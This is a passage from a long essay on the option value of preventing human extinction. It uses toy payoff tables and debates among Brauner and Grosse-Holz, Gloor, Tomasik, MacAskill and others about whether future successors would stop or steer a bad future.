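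On that assumption, the option adds about a third as much value as a perfect chooser would, compared with 9% in the table. It would be worth 0.07 if successors stopped about a third of all bad futures, regardless of how bad they were, and never stopped a good one. If they mostly stopped the milder ones, as in the objection, they would have to stop more than a third. So the option seems to be worth considerably more in the model than in the table. Since the table was only an illustration, the model probably better reflects what Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought the option was worth.

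A flat distribution, with every value from −1 to 1 equally likely, would fit the same interval and give much the same answer, with a perfect chooser adding 0.25. But a 90% interval leaves out the remaining 10% of futures, and those might matter more than all the rest. Suppose the original distribution also included a 1% chance of a future worth −50 and a 1% chance of one worth +50. The interval would widen only slightly, to about 0.95 on each side, and the average would still be zero, but a perfect chooser would now add about 0.71. If real successors never prevented the −50 future, they would still add only about 0.07, which would now be a tenth of the possible gain.

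This matters because people who worry about s-risks usually have in mind a future that is unlikely but far worse than an ordinary bad outcome. A model that gave little weight to such extremes would overstate option value as a share of what we need.

For someone whose estimate of the future is almost exactly balanced, though, the share doesn't matter much. If survival was worth −0.05 before counting the option, adding 0.07 makes it worth +0.02. As with the break-even chances above, the option matters almost only to people whose estimates are very close to zero.

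### Stopping a good future by mistake

The calculation so far assumes that nobody stops a good future by mistake. The formula counts such mistakes as losses, and each one can be large. In the table, the good future is worth +100, while the bad one that good actors would stop is worth only −10. If good actors always stopped the bad future but also had a 10% chance of wrongly giving up the good one, the expected loss from those mistakes would be 2.5, which would cancel the entire gain.

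Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that a wider choice between strategies can be harmful if successors have bad values or a poor understanding of the world. They don't expect harm from the option to stop, because altruistic successors are unlikely to hold back in exactly the wrong cases. But the option could do harm even if successors were right most of the time, because the futures they wrongly gave up could be so valuable that losing them outweighed the gain from rightly stopping others.

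Suppose good actors spend centuries investigating which moral view is right and reach the correct answer 90% of the time, whichever view that is. They settle space if they conclude that the balanced view is right, and hold back otherwise. They will prevent the −10 future nine times out of ten, which gains 2.25 in expectation, but they will give up the +100 future one time in ten, which loses 2.5. The option leaves things slightly worse, even though these successors are well-meaning and usually right. With these numbers, they would have to be right more than about 91% of the time for the option to help.

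Sensible successors wouldn't follow their conclusion so mechanically, though. If they concluded against settling but knew their research was only 90% reliable, settling would still have a 10% chance of being worth +100 and a 90% chance of being worth −10. That averages +1, so they would go ahead. Because they would never use the option, it would be worth nothing, which is still better than doing harm. If their research was 95% reliable, settling would have an expected value of −4.5 after a conclusion against it, and they would hold back. The option would then be worth 1.125, less than half of the 2.5 it is worth to successors who never make mistakes.

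I think this is the best defence of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim. Successors who take the stakes and their own fallibility into account will rarely make the option harmful, but allowing for their mistakes reduces an already small gain.

 

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value* raises the possibility that a small group might end a wonderful future. The defence doesn't cover this case, because such a group needn't share the wider civilisation's values or care how reliable its own reasoning is. A 10% chance of this happening to the +100 future in the table would again cancel the whole gain.

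Rozendal would count that loss against the option, while Brauner and Grosse-Holz would not, because they include only altruistic decisions to hold back. If we leave it out, we can treat the group's attack as one more extinction risk and lower our estimate of V accordingly. Either approach works, as long as we don't subtract the same loss twice.

One reader of Winston's post made the broader point that option value also brings "option disvalue", such as the option of losing control and ending up in a worst-case future. On the table's balanced view, stopping the good future by mistake would lose 100, and losing control of it to indifferent actors would lose 105, because their future is valued at −5. On the downside-focused view, losing control would lower the value from −10 to −100, a loss of 90. This danger belongs in the formula's V, the value of the future when nobody stops it, so it makes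 survival itself look worse.

Guarding against the small group may also conflict with keeping the option available. A civilisation spread over many star systems would be very hard for a few people to destroy, which protects a good future, but for the same reason nobody could easily end it if it turned out to be bad.

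## When well-meaning successors could still be badly wrong

In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's table, settling space is worth −100 on the downside-focused view if indifferent actors do it, but only −10 if good actors do. Much of the objection depends on this difference, which comes from assuming that successors with good values would run a fairly good civilisation even if nobody ever stopped it. One reply is that kind and careful people who are wrong about an important moral question could do as much harm as people who don't care.

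Lukas Gloor's 2018 essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which Winston's post quotes, describes a future that might fit. In this "flawed paradise", most people are happy, but 1% live in constant misery. This would be close to the best possible future on an upside-focused view, but much worse than a continuation of today's world on a strongly downside-focused one, because the number of miserable people could be enormous. In a civilisation of a thousand trillion, it would be ten trillion.

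Gloor points out that humans value creating sentient life, so successors with human values might create suffering that they fail to notice. His examples are animals in simulations of nature that people run for their beauty, and characters in sophisticated virtual reality games. But he also expects a compassionate superintelligent AI to prevent most of the suffering that an indifferent one would cause, so he probably doesn't consider this the typical case.

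### Changing one number

Suppose good actors would do just as much harm on the downside-focused view as indifferent actors. We can change the −10 to −100 and leave the other numbers alone:

| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Downside-focused view** | −100 | −100 |
| **Balanced view** | −5 | +100 |

Each case still has a 25% chance. If nobody can stop, survival is worth (−100 − 5 − 100 + 100) / 4 = −26.25. If good actors discover that the downside-focused view is right and hold back, the −100 for that case becomes 0 and survival is worth −1.25. The option is therefore worth 25, which is ten times as much as before and about half of the 51.25 that a perfect chooser would add.

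The covariance between how bad a future is and whether successors would stop it also changes sign, from −9.44 in the original table to +10.56, because the one future that successors can stop is now as bad as any other. According to the objection, this covariance is strongly negative, but changing one made-up number is enough to make it positive.

The option would also change the verdict for many more people. In the original table, it did so only for someone who put the chance of good actors between 51.2% and 53.8%. With the new number, it does so for everyone who puts that chance above 51.2%. Survival still breaks even at 51.2% with the option, but without the option its value is never positive, because even if good actors were certain to be in charge, their +100 and −100 would cancel out.

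However, survival with the option is worth −1.25 in both tables. The option is worth more in the second table only because the future without it would be much worse. Someone who already assumed that good successors would stop in time has no new reason to be optimistic.

Successors also don't need to be as reliable as before. In the original table, good actors whose research was right 90% of the time would never use the option. Now settling when the future would be bad loses 100, and so does holding back when it would be good. If their research came out against settlement, going ahead would have an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80, so they would hold back. The option would be worth 20 to them, after subtracting the value of the good futures they gave up by mistake.

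The reply still has some tension in it, because it depends on successors who could easily go badly wrong but would usually find out in time. Good actors would do this much harm only if they settled space while seriously mistaken about morality, and the option is worth 25 only if they correct the mistake before settling. If they corrected it in only 10% of the cases where the downside-focused view was right, and never wrongly gave up a good future, the gain would fall back to 2.5.

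### Doubts about morality and doubts about motives

This helps explain why Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option can be worth a lot to people who doubt their own moral views but nothing to people who doubt their successors' motives.

Two people can accept the altered numbers and still value the option differently. Ana is sure that good actors will control the future but is evenly divided between the moral views. Survival is worth 0 to her if successors can't stop and 50 if they can, so the option is worth 50. Ben is sure that the balanced view is right but thinks good and indifferent actors are equally likely. Survival is worth 47.5 to him with or without the option, because indifferent actors wouldn't use it and good actors would have no reason to.

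The claim that the option is worth nothing to people with Ben's kind of doubt needs a small qualification. If Ben were instead sure of the downside-focused view, the option would raise the value of survival from −100 to −50, because good actors would hold back. He would gain only their restraint, since he would already know what they would discover. Survival would still look bad to him because of the futures that indifferent actors control.

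It may be hard to tell whether one doubts successors' motives or their knowledge. Suppose successors create billions of simple digital minds and ignore signs of suffering in them. The successors might be selfish, or they might sincerely believe that such minds feel nothing. More research could correct that belief, but it wouldn't make selfish successors care. Someone who predicts that successors will mistreat these minds, but not why, can't yet say how much option value survival has.

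### How much Gloor concedes

Gloor already concedes that some downside risk would remain after long reflection. The reply is, in effect, that this risk might be ten times larger than assumed in the original table.

The discoveries that he thinks could change our view of these risks might come from infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe, or from anthropics, the study of what we can infer from our own existence. The option to stop couldn't relieve suffering that already existed elsewhere, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain that it could still help, because successors who knew more about the universe could hold back if they found little suffering to relieve and go ahead if they found a lot.

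Gloor's third concession concerns the link between the moral views people reach and the kind of future they make. Suppose someone thinks that they and their successors are each equally likely to end up with upside-focused or downside-focused views. They also expect that upside-focused successors would build a future worth 100 by upside-focused standards, while downside-focused successors would build a small, cautious future worth 20 by those same standards. If this person came to hold an upside-focused view, and their successors' conclusions were unrelated to their own, they would expect a future worth 60. If everyone who reflected carefully tended to reach the same conclusion, they should expect something closer to 100.

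These concessions don't persuade Gloor that small credences in upside-focused views, such as 1% to 20%, make preventing extinction a top priority. He thinks option value becomes highly relevant only once those credences are reasonably large. The table gives similar results, if we let the balanced view stand for upside-focused views, since it has far more to gain from settlement than to lose. With the option in place, survival breaks even at these chances of good actors:

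| Credence in the balanced view | Chance of good actors needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% |
| 50% | 51.2% |
| 80% | 23.1% |

These figures are the same whether the disputed cell is −10 or −100, because the option turns it into 0 either way. They also show only when survival stops looking bad. Making it a top priority to protect survival would require a stronger case. Someone with 10% credence in the balanced view could value the option highly and still think survival was bad overall, unless they were about 90% sure that good actors would be in charge.

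Gloor says the option value argument is much weaker than its supporters suppose for people torn between upside-focused and downside-focused views. His apparent disagreement with Brauner and Grosse-Holz is resolved by a difference in assumptions, since they have in mind someone who is optimistic about future agents and Gloor is less optimistic.

### Humanity's option and one's own

So far, we have assumed that good actors want exactly what we would want after reflection. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, doubts that reflective humans would be like that. He was the reader who replied to Winston that the option value argument works best for someone who will personally make the later choice. He wrote that humanity as a whole is a very different agent from himself, and that he expects it to often choose "the exact opposite" of what he would.

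His examples are values that people could hold sincerely after much thought. A future civilisation might accept enormous s-risks in exchange for enormous benefits. It might believe that wrongdoers deserve harsh punishment, and could use better technology to make them suffer for far longer. It might punish outsiders and people with unorthodox beliefs, or value free will more than preventing harm, as some theologians do when they explain why God allows evil. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik also judged that settling space, even if guided by human values, would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. He still recommended making such a future more humane over trying to prevent it, because so many other people care about humanity spreading into space.

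Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that successors are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we want, but they make an exception for people with very unusual values. They mention Tomasik, who thinks fundamental physics might involve suffering. Even if future people came to share his concern for sentience in physics, he thinks they would be more likely to make physics livelier, which would make things worse by his standards.

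We can add this disagreement to the altered table. Let p be the chance that good actors reach the same verdict on settlement that you would reach after ideal reflection, whichever verdict that is. The option is then worth 25 × (2p − 1), which is 25 if they always agree with you, 20 if they agree 90% of the time, and 0 if they agree half the time. If they agree only 20% of the time, it is worth −15, because they mostly give up the good futures and keep the bad ones.

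Someone sure of a downside-focused view wouldn't consider the option harmful in this way, because they would welcome any decision to hold back. They would worry instead that successors might rarely if ever decide to hold back.

DiGiovanni argues that any civilisation that survives for long will probably be biased against suffering-focused views and in favour of spreading life. A species whose members all thought that happiness couldn't make up for suffering would be less likely to reproduce, and so would a culture that discouraged having children. People who express such views also risk seeming ungrateful or gloomy. DiGiovanni accepts that later generations might know more about ethics and make better use of the future than we would, but that doesn't mean the future will be good.

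This bias would make our successors' conclusions less informative. Suppose the two moral views are equally likely to be right, and successors always recognise the balanced view when it is correct but recognise the downside-focused view only 20% of the time when that is correct. If they concluded in favour of settlement, the chance that the downside-focused view was right would fall only from 50% to 44%. The option would be worth 5, since they would stop only a fifth of the bad futures. But we could take a decision to hold back very seriously, because they would have reached it despite their bias.

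A belief's origin doesn't show that it is false, though. Evolution gave people a strong wish to live, but most lives might still be worth living. DiGiovanni discusses a different bias alleged by critics of suffering-focused views, who say that people may undervalue the happiness of a vast population because they can't properly imagine how much there would be. If both biases are real, we and our successors could be wrong in either direction.

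Someone might also decide to care about what successors conclude, even where it differs from their own view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who is willing to discard his idiosyncratic judgements and cares directly about the values other people reach on reflection. A thoughtful civilisation that disagreed with his present opinions would therefore be much less of a problem for him. Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave open whether someone should keep their own values if most reflective altruists held the opposite ones.

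Gloor would defer less to our successors because he thinks careful reflection would lead different people to different, internally consistent views in population ethics, the study of how to value lives that might or might not exist. If there is no single correct answer, our successors' conclusion is weaker evidence of what we would conclude. He is more willing to change his mind about which beings matter morally, so he might value an option that led to discoveries about insects or digital minds more than one that led to a new consensus on population ethics.

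### Waiting for a long reflection

Successors who might be badly wrong could give themselves more time to reflect. *Long reflection*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, describes a proposal that humanity should first make itself safe, then spend a long period working out what is valuable, and only then arrange the universe's resources to match. Toby Ord suggests a period of centuries or more, and MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA 2020) reprints a passage in which the Global Priorities Institute asks whether such a period would be warranted before an irreversible decision like spreading to the stars.

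Waiting this long might lose surprisingly little value. Gloor quotes Bostrom's estimate that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a million years of reflection would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

The larger problem is whether anyone could enforce the wait. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post with excerpts from an article by the economist, shows that he doubts it mainly because small local choices often push in the same direction and can add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

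Hanson's objection is strongest against a plan to prevent every irreversible change. The option to stop requires only that nobody settles space in the meantime, a narrower rule that is perhaps easier to enforce. But that rule wouldn't keep people's values from changing for the worse while they waited.

Preparing for the reflection could also eliminate some of the choices it was meant to protect. Critics in the wiki entry *Long reflection* argue that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require irreversible decisions about global governance, cognitive enhancement and space settlement. For example, a world government might be the safest way to prevent extinction but also the hardest institution to undo if people later decided it was a mistake. Preventing extinction can therefore close off options, although the option value argument treats it as a way to preserve them.

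A longer wait might not make people wiser, either. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. The reader of Winston's post who warned of "option disvalue" adds that people might never agree, or that malevolent people might take over the process. This reader also suspects that we only have the illusion of being able to choose a long reflection, and concludes that there is no substitute for reflecting now. That seems right for decisions we have to make soon, but we could work on those questions today and still try to delay settlement.

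Even someone who trusted only themselves could be disappointed. *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a hypothetical smart person who sincerely wants to be ethical and becomes superintelligent through a process of reflection they endorse. That person might still not end up ethical, because the process is only a proxy for their true values, and following a proxy to extremes can lead far from what it was meant to track. Gloor sees a similar difficulty in designing such a process, which has to be open enough to change our minds but not so open that we lose the principles we are certain we want to keep.

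### What each side has to assume

The reply works only for a person who thinks that well-meaning successors could make a terrible moral mistake but would probably discover it before settling space. That person must also accept that the successors' discoveries would be right by the person's own standards. The reply therefore suits someone who is unsure about ethics, has fairly ordinary values and expects careful people to agree eventually.

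Critics can answer this in two ways. They can say that good successors' mistakes would be mild, as in the original table, or they can agree with Tomasik that reflective people might do terrible things and see no reason to stop. Either answer implies that the option is worth little, but critics can't give both answers about the same successors. Critics who agree with Tomasik can no longer base the objection on the assumption that thoughtful, caring people would run a good future anyway. They have to count successors as past the threshold only if the successors' values are close to those they themselves would hold on reflection. The more unusual those values are, the fewer successors will qualify.

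## Whether a good future leaves anything for successors to improve

Suppose the critics are right that successors wise enough to stop a bad future would rarely be in one. Their future could still be good but far from the best possible. Even if they would never choose to end it, they might make it several times better, so they could gain a lot from the option to steer it.

How much successors could improve a good future depends on how much better a near-best future would be. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against a view they call Dichotomy. On this view, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can produce a result in between. They argue against Dichotomy because it is the main support for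 Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

Dichotomy also matters for option value, though MacAskill and Assadi's article isn't about that. If Dichotomy were true, any civilisation that was doing well would already be close to the best possible, and its leaders could gain very little by changing course. MacAskill and Assadi examine three arguments for Dichotomy.

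### Would every decent civilisation end up near the best?

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would eventually achieve something like 90%. They compare this to gravity, in which a planet either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

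Their counterexample is an immortal dictator with total power. No rival or evolutionary pressure would constrain the dictator, so the future would depend on what this person wanted. They might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid learning it in case it changed their preferences. A freer society could also miss the best futures if people misunderstood morality, put their own interests first, or couldn't undo earlier decisions. Great wealth wouldn't necessarily help, because people might spend it on building ever more temples to their god.

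A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the article, thought some convergence was still likely. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should reach similar views as they pool their evidence, and would then aim for similar futures. The reader admitted that this wouldn't work for people committed to particular causes, such as helping chickens or helping cows. The argument also doesn't show that these similar futures would be good, since everyone could agree on the wrong moral theory.

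Even if civilisations converged on the best path, the option to steer would still matter, because a civilisation that rose from 1% to 90% of possible value would probably have done so by learning and changing course. The exception is if cultural evolution pushed every society into the same form whatever anyone decided, but then successors wouldn't have the option to steer.

### What if value has a ceiling?

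Near-best futures would be easier to reach if value had an upper limit. One view of this kind, bounded total utilitarianism, adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling:

**V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)**

Here each w is one individual's wellbeing. If f is the function tanh, which levels off at 1, a total wellbeing of 2 has a value of 0.964 and a total of 4 has a value of 0.999, so successors who doubled everyone's wellbeing from 2 to 4 in total would make the future less than 4% better.

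Many people would find it plausible that there is a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with a restored natural world and very little suffering. Intuitively, no future is so good that we should give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

However, the ceiling would have to be at a convenient height, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it but high enough that we aren't close already, since otherwise we would gain little from a long future. A ceiling also makes the value of our actions depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared, which seems absurd.

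Numerous aliens would create another problem, because humanity could then change the universe's total wellbeing only slightly, and a small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. If value is the tanh of total wellbeing and the starting total is 1, adding 0.002 is worth almost exactly twice as much as adding 0.001. Successors who doubled humanity's contribution would therefore nearly double its value, despite the ceiling.

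MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can be, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Without such a limit, futures could range from slightly bad to unimaginably terrible, and Dichotomy would be false. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit on how good things can be, a chance much above one in 10²² that someone will use all those resources to make things as bad as possible would make survival bad in expectation.

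The reader who commented on convergence also questioned whether there would ever be vast numbers of lives not worth living, since people who would rather die could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists. But a chicken on a factory farm can't choose to end its life, and digital minds might not be able to either.

### What if only the best use of resources matters?

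MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. If valorium is more than a thousand times better than almost anything else a civilisation is likely to make, a future full of it would be superb, and nearly every other future would be worth almost nothing by comparison, even if everyone in it was happy.

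Most of the likely arrangements of matter could have value even though most possible ones are worthless. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors can make one. Evidence from human experience is mixed on how much better the best arrangements might be. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences might be far better than the rest. But our sense of brightness, loudness or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about whether valorium is that much better.

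If it is, successors could make their future a thousand times better by discovering it. Dichotomy would then make the option to steer more valuable. Of the three arguments, only the ceiling argument implies that wise successors would have little left to improve.

### Futures between the extremes

Different groups may end up controlling different parts of the universe. MacAskill and Assadi think star systems might be easy to defend. If so, the original division could last indefinitely. If groups that used resources in the best way controlled 30% of them, and everyone else produced almost nothing of value, the future would achieve about 30% of the value that was possible. The share could be anything from 0% to 100%, so futures needn't cluster at the extremes.

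The reader who expected some convergence replied, correctly, that having a vast number of territories would make possible futures more alike, because differences between territories would average out. Suppose each territory has an independent 10% chance of using its resources in the best way. The standard deviation of the overall share of resources used that way is about 9.5 percentage points with ten territories, but only 0.3 with 10,000. However, nearly all futures with 10,000 territories would achieve about 10% of what was possible. Wise successors would have plenty to improve, though they would have to persuade thousands of independent territories to change.

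Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who can't decide whether futures cluster at the extremes or spread out evenly should expect some to fall in the middle. This might not follow if the best futures would be far better when Dichotomy was true, since their value could dominate the average. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that this reasoning would always favor the most extreme view. It would give even more weight to a view on which the best uses are 100,000 times better than the rest, and more still to one on which they are ten billion times better.

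Another commenter on the forum proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that moved us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. An exception would be an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a useless one. If this is correct, successors have a great deal to gain from steering the future before a lock-in, but most of that value may be lost afterwards.

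### How far a good future is from the best

A future could achieve a tiny fraction of what is possible and still be wonderful by our standards. One contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best one would be barren or neutral. Our own world, without any pain or harm, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

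Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. But people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect most people to aim at the same future. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are most pleasant, or which kinds of mind could produce them most efficiently. Each might then think the other's ideal future wastes most of its resources.

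They are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Such a deal would be harder if both groups always wanted more resources. Threats could also ruin these arrangements. For example, someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who did care gave up resources.

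After working through these arguments with Moorhouse, MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5% to 10% of what it might be. His earlier estimate was below 1%.

We can't infer from an average of 10% how much a good civilisation could improve. There might be a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of a worthless one, in which case good civilisations would have nothing left to gain. Or every future might achieve 10% of the best future's value, and then successors could make theirs up to ten times better. If MacAskill and Assadi are right to reject Dichotomy, the actual distribution probably lies between these two cases.

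### Counting successors' choices once

We can add this potential improvement to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's table. On the balanced view, there is a 25% chance that good actors produce a future worth +100. If the best possible future were worth +1,000 and wise successors could reach it, the expected value of survival would rise by 0.25 × 900 = 225. The option to stop added only 2.5, so the option to steer would be worth 90 times as much.

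But the good actors in the table already want exactly what we would want on reflection. The +100 is the value of the future they would create with everything they had learned, so it includes any improvements they would make. If +100 is too low, we should replace it with a better estimate. Adding the value of their improvements to it would count those improvements twice.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz avoid this mistake by adding only the option to stop, since other parts of their estimate already allow for successors learning and adapting. For instance, they are fairly optimistic about the future partly because they expect successors to have more intelligence, knowledge and time to reflect than we do, and powerful tools for getting what they want. They also consider that successors might find suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it.

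Suppose a future would be worth 20 if successors never changed course and 60 if they steered it well, with extinction counted as 0. If we are sure that they will steer it well, survival is worth 60. We can reach that figure in two ways, but it is also easy to count the steering twice:

| Calculation | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| Value without steering, plus the gain from steering: 20 + 40 | 60 |
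| Value with steering | 60 |
| Value with steering, plus the gain from steering again: 60 + 40 | 100 (wrong) |

Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth 0.6, but someone who used the last row would value it at 1.0.

The widget factory shows the same problem. Waiting was worth $773, which already included the $173 the firm gained from being able to wait, so adding the $173 again would count it twice. According to the OECD, economists adjust the usual cost-benefit rule to include quasi-option value when a decision is uncertain and irreversible but people can learn more before making it. Quasi-option value corrects for learning that the simpler calculation ignored, so a calculation that already allowed for learning wouldn't need it.

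Supporters of the option value argument therefore face a dilemma. If an estimate leaves out the option to stop, they can add it, but critics can reply that its value is small. They can instead appeal to the option to steer, which may be very valuable, but most of that value is already included in any estimate based on the expectation that wise successors will create a good future.

The critics rely on steering too. Premise 3 of the objection was that futures run by successors past the threshold are mostly good even if nobody ever stops them. Those futures are good partly because these successors keep noticing and fixing problems. The critics can still conclude that the option to stop adds little. But if they claimed that successors' choices in general add little, they would undermine their own reason for expecting those futures to be good.

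### Who should change their estimate?

The option to steer could still matter to someone whose estimate of the future's value leaves it out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's calculation about chickens, fish and beetles assumed that a civilisation much like ours would settle space. Anyone who judged survival by that calculation alone would miss much of what wiser successors might do differently. In the example above, this person should raise their estimate from 20 to 60. If the future were instead worth −20 without steering and +20 with it, the correction would change their mind about whether survival was good.

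This correction leaves no separate reason for survival to add. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, uses a model with no separate term for option value. In the model, the value of the future is the chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, multiplied by the expected value of the future if we do. If the chance of surviving is 80% and the expected value given survival is 10% of that of the best feasible future, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. MacAskill and Trammell define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of the futures we think possible. The 10% already includes whatever successors achieve by steering.

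A large gain from steering also doesn't guarantee that survival is good. If successors could improve a future from −50 to −10, their steering would be worth 40, but the future would still be worse than extinction. *Quasi-option value* (1987), a paper in environmental economics, draws a similar distinction between the value of being able to learn before developing a natural area, which is always positive, and the net benefit of preserving the area, which can be negative.

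We also cannot assume that successors will guide the future equally well in every world where preventing extinction makes a difference. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that we are equally likely to be in a well-run world, where the future would achieve 19% of its potential, or a badly run one, where it would achieve only 1%, so the average is 10%. They suppose that the risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one.

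If our efforts have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world, and the expected value of the future falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth only about a fifth of what the 10% average suggested. MacAskill and Trammell say this is debatable, because technology that advanced unusually fast might make both a catastrophe and an excellent future more likely. But if they are right, successors will tend to steer worst in the worlds most at risk of catastrophe, so even the option to steer may be worth least there.

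## How likely wiser and better-motivated successors are

How much the option to stop is worth depends on who our successors are. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's original table, it is worth 5 multiplied by the chance that good actors control the future. Nobody can measure this chance. Inferring it from things we can measure, such as how people treat animals today or how much billionaires give away, takes a lot of judgement, because the civilisation in question might exist thousands of years from now.

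### Parallel, orthogonal and opposed preferences

Brauner and Grosse-Holz focus on other-regarding preferences, which are preferences about the world that a person would have even if the outcome never affected them. A parent who wants their child to be happy, even if the parent would never find out, has such a preference. So does someone who wants an enemy to suffer and has nothing to gain from it.

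They then compare our successors' other-regarding preferences with the ones we would have after ideal reflection. The preferences are parallel if successors want exactly what we would want. They are orthogonal if successors care about things we would be neutral about, and vice versa. They are anti-parallel if successors value exactly what we would disvalue.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect successors who care about moral reflection to end up with values closer to ours than opposed to them. Such successors would probably be more intelligent than we are, and have more time to think and more philosophy to draw on. They might also know things that we can't, for example because a machine let them experience what another creature feels.

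Even if successors don't reflect, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect orthogonal preferences far more often than opposed ones. Suppose we would conclude, after reflection, that a certain kind of being ought to be free. Our successors might easily not care about these beings, but it would be strange if they specifically wanted them to be unfree.

The evidence that our successors will be well motivated comes from how people are now. All else equal, most people want others to be happy, and far fewer want suffering in general. Societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that this is hard to quantify. In a rough calculation that they describe as wild guesses, they assume that successors will spend 40 times as many resources on aims that match ours as on aims opposed to them. DiGiovanni, also without data, thinks the ratio should be 10 at most,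 because successors who meant to help might increase extreme suffering by spreading life.

Orthogonal preferences can still lead to conflict. Conservationists want to preserve ecosystems, while people who worry about wild animals want them to suffer less. These goals aren't opposites, but the two groups may disagree about whether to destroy a habitat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the two groups would still have much more room for compromise than people whose preferences were opposed.

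This supports optimism about the future in general more than it supports the option to stop, which depends on successors whose preferences are at least partly parallel to ours.

### Would reflection lead people to the same views?

In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would eventually reach the correct moral view and act on it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator probably would, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are much more doubtful.

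Values have changed in a fairly consistent direction so far. According to the World Values Survey, societies that industrialise tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression. But not every possible explanation implies that the trend will continue. Liberal values might have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win major wars. Or they might help modern economies to grow, in which case they could lose this advantage once AI does most of the work. And since we grew up with modern values, we would probably see any change towards them as progress.

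Past reforms also often depended on people demanding better treatment for themselves, as when workers went on strike or women campaigned for the vote. Chickens can't make such demands, and people could design digital minds that never complained, even if those minds were badly off.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think today's moral agreement is much evidence about the future either. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres in any direction, but they could be very far apart after each walks 100 miles.

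Advanced AI could help people reflect on their views for far longer than they can now. Each person might be able to run billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years, and AI advisers could correct the factual mistakes that cause many of today's disagreements. But people might ignore the results, or ask only for advice that fits what they already believe. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their worldview, and people could choose AI advisers the same way.

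MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they might seem so alien that most people, like the immortal dictator, would avoid learning them or refuse to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same moral views.

These arguments are mostly about whether people will create a near-best future, which may require agreement about details such as which experiences are most valuable. Choosing to stop requires much less agreement. Two people could disagree completely about the best possible life and still both refuse to fill a galaxy with miserable minds. So someone could accept MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about convergence and still think that successors would often recognise a terrible future. Successors would be less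 likely to recognise it if they disagreed about whether the minds in it could suffer.

### What very rich successors would pay for

Successors who recognise that a future would be terrible must also care enough to give something up to avoid it. One argument that they would is that they would be very rich. People usually benefit less from each additional amount they spend on themselves, but someone who wants to save lives may care about the thousandth life as much as the first. So as people get richer, we should expect them to spend a growing share of their money on moral aims, even if they care about those aims only a little.

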